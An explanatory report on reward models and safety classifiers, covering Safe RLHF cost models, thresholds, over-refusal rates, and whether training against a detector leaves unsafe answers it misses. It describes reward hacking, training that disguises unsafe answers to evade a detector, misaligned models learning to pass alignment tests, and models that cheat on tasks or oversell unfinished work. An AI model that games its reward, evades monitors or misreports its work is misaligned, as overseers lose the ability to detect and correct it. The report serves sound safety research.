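# Reward models as detectors of unsafe content and as training signals

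## What reward models and moderation classifiers do

A reward model is a machine learning model that gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers use these scores to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers. A moderation classifier, which many papers call a guard model or guardrail, labels a user's prompt or a language model's answer as safe or unsafe, normally so that an application can block or flag unsafe text. Developers usually make both by training an existing language model further, and both take the same kind of input. A developer might therefore want to use one for the other's work, or at least build both from the same rules and examples. In this report, "detector" means any model that people use to identify unsafe content, whether they built it as a reward model or a moderation classifier.

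### Building and using a reward model

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model (the "trained model") so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

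*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) cites "How can I kill a Python process?" as a harmless request with alarming wording. Suppose the language model produces two answers to this prompt. Answer A gives the command that ends the process, and answer B apologises and declines. An annotator picks A. In practice, annotators often handle more than two answers at a time. At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues had them sample four per prompt and rate each from 1 to 7, and four answers with different ratings yield six pairs. Another language model can compare the answers instead. This scales better, but according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the comparisons may inherit that model's biases.

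To turn such choices into scores, developers attach a small extra layer to a language model, so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

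Training maximises the probability of the observed choices by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.82 that A is chosen, and the loss for this pair is about 0.20. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would be about 1.70. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the difference, the probability or the loss, so a preference score has no built-in zero. *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's book, lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities that a reward model compresses into a single score.

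In the reinforcement learning stage the trained model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to maximise as

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL term measures how far the trained model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. In the Python example, answer A becomes more likely and answer B becomes less likely. Developers of production systems usually repeat this process, updating the preference data, the safety rules and the reward model. Some methods, most notably Direct Preference Optimization, don't use a separate reward model, according to a survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human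 Feedback* (2026). Developers who use these methods have no reward model to reuse.

### Building and using a moderation classifier

Work on a moderation classifier starts from a content policy, the written rules for which content a service allows. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier whose policy covers nine categories, from violence to copyright violation. The team gathered over 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers to match that policy. Because safety-trained models rarely produce unsafe text, the team took unsafe answers from base models without that training. It also wrote pairs of similar prompts, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to stop the classifier from treating the word "make" as a warning sign. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and the team checked the votes against a small set that people had labelled.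 Each example is labelled on its own, whereas preference data records only which of two answers is better.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people curate thousands of examples under a content policy, and a traditional classifier infers the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. The classifier never receives the text of the policy. *RSafe* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation model was trained on over 150,000 labelled samples. Some newer models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, take the policy as part of their input, so a developer can change the rules without retraining.

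The classifier typically outputs a probability that the text is unsafe, and a threshold turns the probability into a verdict. The threshold may be 0.5, as in the comparison of guard models in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), or a value that the developers tune on separate validation data, as in *PGuard* (2026). An application can check the prompt before the language model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. *GSPR* (2025) describes a setup in which an unsafe verdict on a prompt blocks it and triggers an automatic refusal.

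Such a classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, might give answer A in the Python example a 0.04 probability of being unsafe and answer B, the refusal, 0.01. Both pass, and the user sees whichever one the language model produced. The classifier rates the refusal as safer while the reward model scores answer A higher, but this difference doesn't affect blocking because both answers are below the threshold. The prompt check carries more risk, because if the word "kill" raises the prompt's probability to 0.6, the application refuses before the language model can answer.

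### What training needs

Reinforcement learning needs a useful ranking of the answers to one prompt, and often all of those answers are safe. For requests that the content policy forbids, the OpenAI annotators rated a good, brief refusal 7, a long-winded refusal lower, and an answer with forbidden content 1. A safe/unsafe label would not distinguish the two refusals.

A reward model that orders answers correctly can still give training almost no signal if its scores are nearly equal, such as 0.501 and 0.500. Razin and colleagues distinguish accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model orders correctly, from reward variance, the spread of its scores across the answers that the model being trained is likely to give. They prove a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold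 drop in variance makes the bound ten times larger. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training does not have, but experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the result.

A yes-or-no verdict is the extreme case. If all eight answers to a prompt are safe, each earns a reward of 1, the variance is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The variance peaks at 0.25, when four answers are safe and four are unsafe. When the Qwen Team trained a model on Qwen3Guard's verdicts, it threw out every prompt whose eight sample answers were all safe or all unsafe. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* that the probabilities classifiers output tend to be too sharply peaked to serve as graded feedback.

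The reward only approximates what the developers want, and training can raise it in ways that nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking. Suppose a reward model overrates length, one of the distortions that Jiang and colleagues list. Training might then lengthen the average answer from 100 to 400 words and raise the average score from 1.0 to 3.0, while the share of answers that readers find satisfactory stays at 60%.

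Reward scores are also used outside training. In reranking, or best-of-N sampling, an application generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.2, 1.4, −0.3 and 0.9, the user sees the second. The application only compares the answers with each other, so if all four were harmful, it would still show the user one of them.

### What moderation needs

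A moderation classifier must judge each text on its own, with one threshold for every prompt, and its operators need to know how often it misses unsafe text and how often it flags safe text. Suppose that 1,000 answers include 100 unsafe ones, and that a classifier flags 80 of the unsafe answers and 45 of the 900 safe ones. Its recall, the share of unsafe answers it catches, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

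F1 depends on how common unsafe content is. If only 100 answers in 100,000 were unsafe, the same 80% recall and 5% false positive rate would give 80 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, and F1 would fall to 0.03. An F1 score from a benchmark with many unsafe examples therefore does not apply to ordinary traffic. Recall and the false positive rate are more informative when reported together, and a classifier can do well on one but poorly on the other. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged almost no harmless medical questions but blocked only 46% of the harmful ones.

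False positives on prompts reach the user as refusals. Over-refusal means declining requests that a system could have answered safely: a chatbot that turns down 30 of 200 harmless requests has an over-refusal rate of 15%. The cause can lie in the filter or in the trained model. Lek and colleagues ran guard models on harmless prompts with unsafe-sounding wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito", and the open guard model WildGuard wrongly flagged about 23% of them. Mu and colleagues used no filter in their comparison. Human evaluators found that a model trained with human safety ratings refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered, against about 2% for a model trained for helpfulness alone. (Mu and colleagues also report an "F1", but theirs combines the rates of not-unsafe and not-over-refusing answers and is a different quantity from a classifier's F1.)

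A classifier can rank texts well and still have its threshold in the wrong place. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of user queries to a chatbot, Lek and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 90.5 out of 100 on a ranking measure that averages over all possible thresholds, but its F1 was only 69.0 with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The Qwen Team's own tests suggest that the threshold didn't match the benchmark's content policy. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", and counting it as safe instead of unsafe raised F1 on ToxicChat from 69.5 to 82.8 but lowered it from 90.8 to 76.3 on Aegis, a benchmark with stricter rules, so neither setting suited both policies.

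Speed also matters for a moderation classifier, because the user waits while it runs. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) puts the delay from existing guardrails at about 250 to 900 milliseconds per request, and presents a small local classifier that takes 37.6 milliseconds and catches 95.9% of harmful prompts. The compact model in *GLiGuard* (2026) has F1 scores competitive with those of models 23 to 90 times its size, at 16 times the throughput. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small high-recall classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. A slow reward model also uses more computing time, but no user is waiting for it during training.

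### Three degrees of reuse

Developers can use the same content policy, the same labelled data or the same model both to detect unsafe content and to provide a training signal. People often confuse these three kinds of sharing, although they differ a good deal in what they connect.

A developer can use the same written content policy for training and moderation but apply it through separate models. OpenAI, for example, trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies and runs separate classifiers to enforce its policies on inputs and outputs.

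Reward models and moderation classifiers can share labelled training data. Lek and colleagues used WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts and answers, to train a moderation classifier, and Jiang and colleagues reused its conversations to train a reward model.

A single model can both block unsafe content and supply the reward for training. The Qwen Team built Qwen3Guard for moderation and then used its verdicts to train a small Qwen chatbot. Jiang and colleagues designed their model for both uses from the start, training it with one loss for safe/unsafe labels and another for pairwise ordering. A moderation classifier can also help with training without supplying the reward. Mu and colleagues used one to select safety-relevant training prompts.

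One practical reason for reuse is the cost of labelling. Collecting examples is slow and expensive, and developers must do it again whenever the rules change. According to Jiang and colleagues, updating a reward model usually means collecting new human annotations, retraining the model and running another round of reinforcement learning. A traditional classifier needs retraining as well, so a developer with two separate data sets must pay to update both. Another reason is to keep training and moderation consistent. If they follow different rules, the filter will block answers that training encouraged, and rules do differ between existing tools. The Qwen Team found that WildGuard fitted the Aegis benchmark well but was far too strict for OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Reusing an existing detector also saves the cost of building a second one.

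A detector may no longer be a reliable check on a model once developers have trained the model against it. Some developers who reused a detector in this way took precautions. The Qwen Team left Qwen3Guard out of the safety evaluation of the chatbot it had trained, citing the risk of a "metric hack", and relied on WildGuard and a larger Qwen model, which had no part in the training. Mu and colleagues reused their graders in part of the evaluation, but acknowledged that the errors might be correlated and added outside classifiers and human evaluators.

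## When a preference score can serve as a safety verdict

Annotators who produce preference data compare answers to the same prompt, whereas a moderation classifier applies one threshold to the answers to all prompts. A reward model can therefore rank every pair of answers to the same prompt correctly and still be useless for blocking unsafe ones. To do both, it needs scores with a zero point that means the same thing on every prompt, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide.

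### Scores without a common zero

The loss on a pair of answers to a prompt x depends only on the difference between their scores. Now add to every score a number b(x), which may differ between prompts but is the same for all answers to one prompt. The difference becomes

[r(x, chosen) + b(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + b(x)] = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The added number cancels, so the loss on this pair stays the same. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because each one is between responses to the same prompt.

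Suppose a reward model trained to prefer safe answers scores a safe answer 5 and an unsafe answer 3 on one prompt, and a safe answer −1 and an unsafe answer −4 on another. Both pairs are in the right order, and their losses are low, at about 0.13 and 0.05. An application that blocks low scores would need a threshold above 3 to block the unsafe answer to the first prompt, but that threshold would also block the safe answer to the second. No threshold classifies more than three of the four answers correctly. Subtracting 4 from both scores on the first prompt and adding 2.5 to both on the second leaves the losses unchanged, but the safe answers now score 1 and 1.5 and the unsafe ones −1 and −1.5, so a threshold of zero separates them perfectly.

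A real reward model's scores can't be shifted on each prompt as freely as this algebra suggests, because a single network computes the scores for all prompts. Developers may also penalise large scores. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a small multiple of the squared scores to the loss in two of their three training rounds. This penalty settles the offset, but without regard to safety. For given differences between scores, the squares are smallest when the scores on each prompt average zero. Two safe answers whose scores differ by 1 would then score 0.5 and −0.5, and so would two unsafe ones.

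### Training on comparisons and training on verdicts

These offsets don't harm training that compares answers within a prompt. Adding b(x) changes the reward of every answer to x by the same amount, so the trained model can't gain from the offset by changing its answers. Many algorithms sample several answers to a prompt and subtract their average score, which removes the offset. In the example, the scores 5 and 3 become +1 and −1, as do the shifted scores 1 and −1.

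The same cancellation appears in the exact solution of the training objective with its KL term. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, derive this solution for a reward combined with a cost. Without the cost it is

new(y | x) = old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Here "old" and "new" are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, λ is the weight of the KL term, and Z(x) is the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Adding b(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(b(x)/λ), so the new probabilities don't change. Adding b(x) doesn't affect reranking either, because reranking only compares answers to the same prompt.

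A yes-or-no verdict provides no training signal when all the sampled answers to a prompt are safe, because they all receive the same reward, which cancels just as b(x) does.

When the model gives a mixture of safe and unsafe answers, the reward does provide a signal, but it only distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones. For example, the starting model might answer a borderline question helpfully 50% of the time, refuse 30% of the time and answer unsafely 20% of the time. With λ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones, the formula multiplies the probability of each safe answer by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling. The model then gives about 60% helpful answers, 36% refusals and 3% unsafe answers. The ratio of helpful answers to refusals is still 5 to 3, so the model refuses more often than before, even though a helpful safe answer was available.

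Replacing the verdict with the classifier's probability breaks the tie, but it may rank the wrong response higher. In the Python example, the refusal would score higher because the classifier rated it slightly safer than the useful command.

### The cost model in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues at Peking University built a cost model, a reward model for harm, whose scores can be compared between answers to the same prompt and also against a zero shared by all prompts. Higher scores mean more harmful answers, and zero is meant to divide safe from unsafe. Crowdworkers provided the annotations, released as the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. When the prompt is "How to become a serial killer", a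 refusal is ranked as less helpful but also less harmful than an answer that complies. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model R, while the harm rankings and the safety labels train the cost model C.

For each pair, the cost model's loss has three terms:

L = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful))
  − log σ(s₁ · C(more harmful))
  − log σ(s₂ · C(less harmful))

The labels s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual pairwise loss, with harm in place of preference. The other two are classification terms, which shrink as the costs of unsafe answers rise above zero and those of safe answers fall below it. If both answers in a pair have the same label, the first term still orders them.

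Reversing the signs of the scores in the earlier example turns them into costs. On the first prompt, the safe answer has a cost of −5 and the unsafe one −3. The pairwise term is still 0.13, but the classification terms add about 3.06, almost all of it because the unsafe answer's cost is on the wrong side of zero. Adding 4 to both costs moves them to −1 and 1. The pairwise term doesn't change, but the classification terms drop to 0.63, so training now favours the version with a usable threshold.

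Dai and colleagues show that the safety labels are comparisons too. They imagine a virtual answer y₀ with a cost of zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an unsafe answer y is more harmful than y₀ is σ(C(y) − 0), or σ(C(y)). The probability that y₀ is more harmful than a safe answer y is σ(0 − C(y)), or σ(−C(y)). The classification terms take these two forms. Nobody has to write y₀, because the labels already record the result of each comparison. Since y₀ costs zero on every prompt, adding b(x) to the real answers' costs would shift them relative to y₀ and change the loss.

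A cost model trained without these labels has no such anchor. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train theirs on pairs alone, yet their safety test compares costs with zero. The test averages the costs of answers to held-out prompts, adds a margin for sampling error, and accepts the trained language model only if the result is zero or lower. The margin accounts for an unrepresentative sample of prompts, but not for a zero that fails to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Adding 1 to every cost could turn a pass into a fail without changing the loss on the preference data. A pass is evidence of safety only if the test has been calibrated separately, for example against labelled answers.

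### How the cost enters training

Dai and colleagues wanted the trained model to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they replaced it with a condition on the average:

maximise average R(x, y), subject to average C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

The number d sets a safety margin. It was 0 in the first of three training rounds and 3 in the other two, when the average cost had to reach −3 or lower. To enforce the condition, the algorithm maximises average R − μ · (average C + d), where μ is a multiplier that sets how heavily harm counts. The multiplier changes during training:

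ln μ(new) = ln μ(old) + α · μ(old) · (average C + d)

In the last two rounds α was 0.04. If μ is 1 and the average cost is −1, the bracket equals 2 and μ rises to about 1.08. If the average cost is −5, the bracket equals −2 and μ falls to about 0.92. Training therefore gives more weight to harm while the model breaks the condition and more to helpfulness once the model meets it.

A cost model with a badly placed zero is a problem for this kind of training as well as for moderation. When μ is fixed, training depends only on the differences in R − μC between answers to one prompt, so any offset b(x) cancels as before. But as Liu and colleagues show, the gradient for the multiplier is the gap between the permitted cost and the average cost, which depends on the absolute level of the costs. Adding 4 to every cost would not change any comparison between answers, but it would push μ up, which could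 make the model refuse more.

The condition depends on the size of each cost as well as its sign. If nine answers have a cost of 1 and a tenth has a cost of −10, the average is −0.1. This meets the condition with d = 0, although a moderation classifier using the same scores would block nine of the ten answers. Meeting the condition therefore does not guarantee that unsafe answers are rare. They did become rare when Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its answers to the evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.45% after three rounds.

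The cost model was a decent but far from perfect detector. A version trained on data from all three rounds predicted 85.83% of the safety labels correctly and ordered 70.44% of the pairs correctly. Part of the ordering error may come from the annotations, since crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time. Label accuracy fell from 95.62% in the first round to about 85% in the next two, for which the researchers had added prompts designed to break the model. These figures don't separate missed harm from false alarms, so they don't show how well the model would work as a filter.

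Dai and colleagues also tried using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost. With GPT-4 as the judge, this improved the trained model's harmlessness much less than the combined cost model did. They also tested fixed cost weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the intermediate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

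### The case against the pairwise term

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that combining the pairwise term with safety labels is a mistake. They say the pairwise term forces a difference between the costs of two harmless answers, which can push the slightly worse one above zero, into the unsafe range. A difference alone doesn't do this, since costs of −4 and −2 fit both the ranking and the labels. They argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels because K answers to a prompt form K(K − 1)/2 pairs but have only K labels. In their example, the safer answer has a fixed cost of −0.9, and five answers are enough to push another safe answer to about +0.1.

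This count doesn't match the loss in Safe RLHF, which includes both labels every time a pair appears. An answer that takes part in four comparisons has four label terms as well as four pairwise terms. Setting the derivative to zero with equal numbers of each gives

σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), so C = −0.45

and the answer stays on the safe side. The result holds more generally if the model can choose each cost freely and annotators never rank a safe answer as more harmful than an unsafe one. Consider the safe answer with the highest cost, and suppose that this cost is positive. Each label term then pushes it down with a strength above one half, while each comparison pushes it up with a strength of at most one half, so the cost falls. The objection would be right about a loss that counted each label once. An answer ranked as more harmful than four others, all at −0.9, would then end up at about +0.7.

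A second calculation by Pandit and colleagues is wrong because it puts the safe answer in the position that Safe RLHF reserves for the more harmful one. They assign the safe answer a cost of −0.92 and the unsafe one 2.61, and report a Safe RLHF loss of 12.2 even though these costs rank the answers correctly. With the answers in the right positions, the loss is about 0.44.

Neither correction proves that the pairwise term is harmless. A neural network can't set each cost independently, so what it learns from ranking harmless answers could still affect its verdicts. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

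### Wording mistaken for harm

The other objection is that the cost model in Safe RLHF reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. Pandit and colleagues support this objection with scores that the cost model and their own classifier gave to the same answers. The scores run from 0 (safest) to 1 (least safe).

| Subject of the prompt | Answer | Safe RLHF cost model | Replacement classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
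| Picking a lock in a novel | Advice to call a locksmith | 0.800 | 0.005 |
| Getting into government databases | Refusal | 0.700 | 0.354 |
| Detecting poison in forensic work | Outline of laboratory methods | 0.598 | 0.020 |
| Killing time at an airport | Suggestions such as reading | 0.586 | 0.018 |
| Crushing the competition at a bake sale | Baking and advertising tips | 0.724 | 0.419 |
| A good place to commit a murder | Refusal | 0.985 | 0.076 |
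| Smuggling information in a dystopian plot | Codes, encryption and secret meetings | 0.839 | 0.994 |

The refusal to help with a murder is the most striking case, because a filter that blocks it would block what safety training encourages. But the examples don't establish that wording is the cause. In a test on 1,000 labelled answers, Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model wrongly flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. If it flags about 91% of safe answers in general, it will flag most of those that contain words like "poison", whether or not the words affect its score. A better test would change one word and keep the meaning, for example by replacing "killing time" with "spending time", and measure how much the score changes.

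That false positive rate is hard to reconcile with other measurements. The cost model caught all 534 unsafe answers in this test, so it was right on 578 of 1,000 answers, or 57.8%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported 85.83% on their own test data. In another test by Pandit and colleagues, it accepted only 94 of 1,000 answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF. Liu and colleagues used Dai and colleagues' evaluation method on 10,000 answers sampled from the first-round Safe RLHF model and found an average cost of −11.64, with a spread of 10.14. If the spread is a standard deviation, at most 43% of those costs could have been positive, whatever their distribution.

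The prompts differed, and harder prompts may explain part of the gap. A different version of the cost model or a misplaced threshold could also explain it. Such a threshold can make a model catch all unsafe content while flagging nearly everything. A ranking measure that averages over thresholds would help show whether the model could still tell safe content from unsafe.

### A classifier as the cost model

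Pandit and colleagues train their harm classifier on labels instead of rankings. They fine-tune the last six layers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which already has safety training, on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier outputs a probability, which serves as the cost. In training, a penalty with a fixed weight (20 in their main experiments) applies only when the average cost in a batch exceeds a limit. A reward model trained on pairs of answers still scores helpfulness.

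The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about this penalty. If rewards lie between −R and R, a weight of at least R/ε is supposed to keep the average cost within ε of the limit. The proof assumes that the best permissible model has an average reward of zero or more. Without that assumption, the weight has to be 2R/ε. In either case, the theorem applies only to the classifier's scores and doesn't protect against harm that the classifier misses.

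The design gives no training signal about the severity of harm, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. A vague unsafe answer and a detailed one have the same label. This may matter little among safe answers, which the reward model can still rank by helpfulness, but it matters more early in training, when all the answers to a prompt may be unsafe and the less harmful ones should get some reward. The labels also don't account for the user's intent. Annotators marked any answer with potentially harmful information as unsafe, which is probably why the dystopian plot in the table scores 0.994. A service with a more permissive content policy would need different labels.

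Some of the evidence for the new classifier is weak. In one report, it was 98% accurate on held-out answers, but there were only 48 of them, 21 unsafe. The classifier caught all 21, but a detector with a true recall of 87% would do the same about one time in twenty. On XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording and 200 harmful ones, the classifier scored 0.91 and the older cost model 0.07 on answers from the Safe RLHF model. The human reviewers scored 0.89, so the score can't simply measure agreement with them. It appears to be the share of answers that a judge accepts as safe, in which case a detector that accepted every answer would get a perfect score.

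The comparison on the 1,000 labelled answers is more informative because Pandit and colleagues first retrained their classifier on the Safe RLHF training data. The classifier missed 8 of 534 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 22 of 466 safe ones, so it was right 97% of the time. This is good evidence that a model trained on labels alone can be an accurate detector on this data. It is weaker evidence against using rankings, since the original cost model performed far below its published accuracy and started from the older LLaMA-7B, which had no chat or safety training.

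The classifier also did well as a training signal. Pandit and colleagues trained four models, one for each combination of cost model and penalty, and tested them on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. With the adjustable multiplier of Safe RLHF, switching to the new classifier raised the share of answers that people judged safe from 57.0% to 71.0%. With the fixed penalty, the share rose from 67.5% to 91.5%. The share that the guard model WildGuard judged safe also rose, from 53.0% to 68.0% with the adjustable multiplier and from 63.5% to 93.5% with the fixed penalty.

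These results conflict with the finding of Dai and colleagues that a classifier's output made a worse cost signal. The new classifier differs from the old cost model in base model, training data and loss, and some of its training data imitated the style of JailbreakBench. A cleaner experiment would train one base model twice on the same annotated pairs, with and without the pairwise term, then compare the two detectors and the models trained on their scores.

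## The argument over training against a detector

When developers use a detector's verdicts as a reward, unsafe answers that the detector misses receive as high a reward as safe ones. Training therefore directly discourages only the unsafe answers that the detector catches, and those that remain tend to be the ones it misses. Some researchers conclude that developers should keep certain detectors out of training and use them only as checks. Others point out that all safety training relies on imperfect judges and often works.

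### What training leaves behind

Suppose a language model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe, and a detector catches 90 of the 100. Developers then train the model against the detector, and training replaces exactly those 90 answers with safe ones. The share of unsafe answers falls from 10% to 1%. But the detector misses all ten that are left, so using it as a filter removes none of them, and using it to evaluate the model gives a measured unsafe rate of zero. A second detector with the same 90% recall, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, catches about nine of the ten.

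Training does no harm in this example. Without it, the filter would have blocked the 90 answers that are now safe and let the same ten through. But developers who expected two layers of protection from one detector have only one, and they can no longer use that detector to measure how many unsafe answers remain.

The result depends on what training does to each kind of unsafe answer. If the model learns something general about harm, training may reduce the unsafe answers that the detector misses as well as those it catches. Or training may disguise answers so that they are still unsafe but the detector misses them. The table assumes that the independent detector catches 90% of unsafe answers of every kind, including disguised ones.

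| Effect of training on the 100 unsafe answers | Unsafe answers left | Left after filtering with the same detector | Left after filtering with an independent detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Replaces the 90 caught answers | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Replaces the 90 caught answers and 5 of the 10 missed ones | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Replaces 80% of the caught and 80% of the missed answers | 20 | 2 | 2 |
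| Replaces 70 caught answers and disguises the other 20 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Disguises all 90 caught answers | 100 | 100 | 10 |

If training removes 80% of both the unsafe answers the detector catches and those it misses, more unsafe answers remain than in the original example, but the detector still catches 90% of them and the filter lets only two through. If training disguises 20 answers, 30 get past the filter, three times as many as without training. In general, training against a detector makes the filtered output worse if it disguises more answers than it removes from those the detector already missed.

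The independent detector is an assumption too. If each detector misses a share q of unsafe answers, and their misses have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated misses, 1 for identical ones), the probability that both miss the same answer is

q² + ρ · q(1 − q)

With q = 0.1, 1 + 9ρ of the original 100 unsafe answers get past both detectors. If ρ is 0.5, the second detector misses 5.5 of the ten that training left behind. Its recall is 45% on those ten, compared with 90% on ordinary unsafe answers.

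Some widely used classifiers also have a recall below 90%. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, guard models from Meta and Google, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. Training that removed only what Llama Guard 3 caught would leave 34 or 35 of the 100 unsafe answers, and an independent detector with the same recall would miss about 12 of those.

### Selecting a model that passes, or training it to pass

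In March 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that checking finished models with a detector is very different from training models against it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay about training on imperfect measures of good behaviour, summarises his argument. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) His example is about whole models, some of which are aligned, meaning they really have the aims their developers intended.

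Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate models are aligned, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of the aligned models and 90% of the misaligned ones. Then 90 aligned models and 90 misaligned ones pass. If developers train candidates one at a time and keep the first that passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Because 18% of candidates pass, this takes between five and six attempts on average.

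The developers might instead train the model with a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test has parameters very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training can then make the model pass through a small change to its parameters, without changing its aims, and the chance that the result is aligned stays at about 10%. The 50% follows mathematically from the set-up, but MacDermott presents the 10% only as the likely outcome, since nobody can be sure which path training will take.

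He compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. Stopping strangers in the street will probably turn up a French speaker, but advertising the sentence and a prize on a poster will attract people who looked up the translation on the way.

MacDermott concedes that selection achieves little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are aligned, and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, which is still only about a 2% chance. He also accepts that developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so they can overfit to a test even if they never train on it, although he thinks this is a much smaller problem in practice.

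His 10% is the result if training disguises every answer the detector catches. The original 1,000-answer example assumes instead that training replaces every caught answer with a safe one. The detector's accuracy doesn't determine which happens.

A reply to MacDermott, *When is it Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy?*, works this out with Bayes' rule:

odds(aligned | passes) = [P(passes | aligned) / P(passes | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

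Both factors on the right depend on how the developers train. If they use the test only to select models, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the prior odds are 1/9, which gives even odds, or 50%. Training on the test may push the ratio down to 1, so that every model passes and the test is useless. But if the same training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers still do better than the 50% they get by selecting. If it raises the share to only 30%, they do worse.

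The reply also disputes how much follows from the closeness of passing and failing models. The effect of rewarding a pass depends on how the rest of the training objective scores the two kinds of model. If it already scores failing models 10 units higher, a 1-unit bonus for passing changes little, but if it scores both equally, the bonus could push misaligned models into passing. Timing may matter as well, because a test that a finished model could easily fool might steer a weaker model towards good behaviour early in training. Finally, developers who can afford only one large training run have to take whatever model comes out, so they need training itself to make alignment likely.

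This shows that MacDermott's conclusion depends on how training changes the share of aligned models, which his example holds fixed. It doesn't show that the share would rise enough in practice.

### Which signals to train on

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* starts from the training that companies already do, including RLHF and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a language model judge answers against written principles. Both methods rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for the behaviour developers want. According to the essay, the resulting models are helpful, honest and harmless in most contexts, although they sometimes cheat on tasks or oversell unfinished work.

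This is good evidence that training on an imperfect proxy can improve behaviour. It is weaker evidence about hidden failures, because people mostly judge these models by their visible answers, which the proxies also scored. The essay accepts that a proxy is much less informative for evaluation once developers have trained on it. It recommends training on some proxies, possibly many, and reserving others for evaluation.

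Researchers disagree about what developers should train on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, would let them train on a model's final output but never on its reasoning or on the techniques they use to analyse it, because the model would learn to defeat those techniques. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises developers to prefer not to train written reasoning to "look nice". Mowshowitz's rule would allow training on a moderation verdict about the final answer. John Wentworth, whom the essay discusses, objects even to this. He argues that rewarding answers that look good also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

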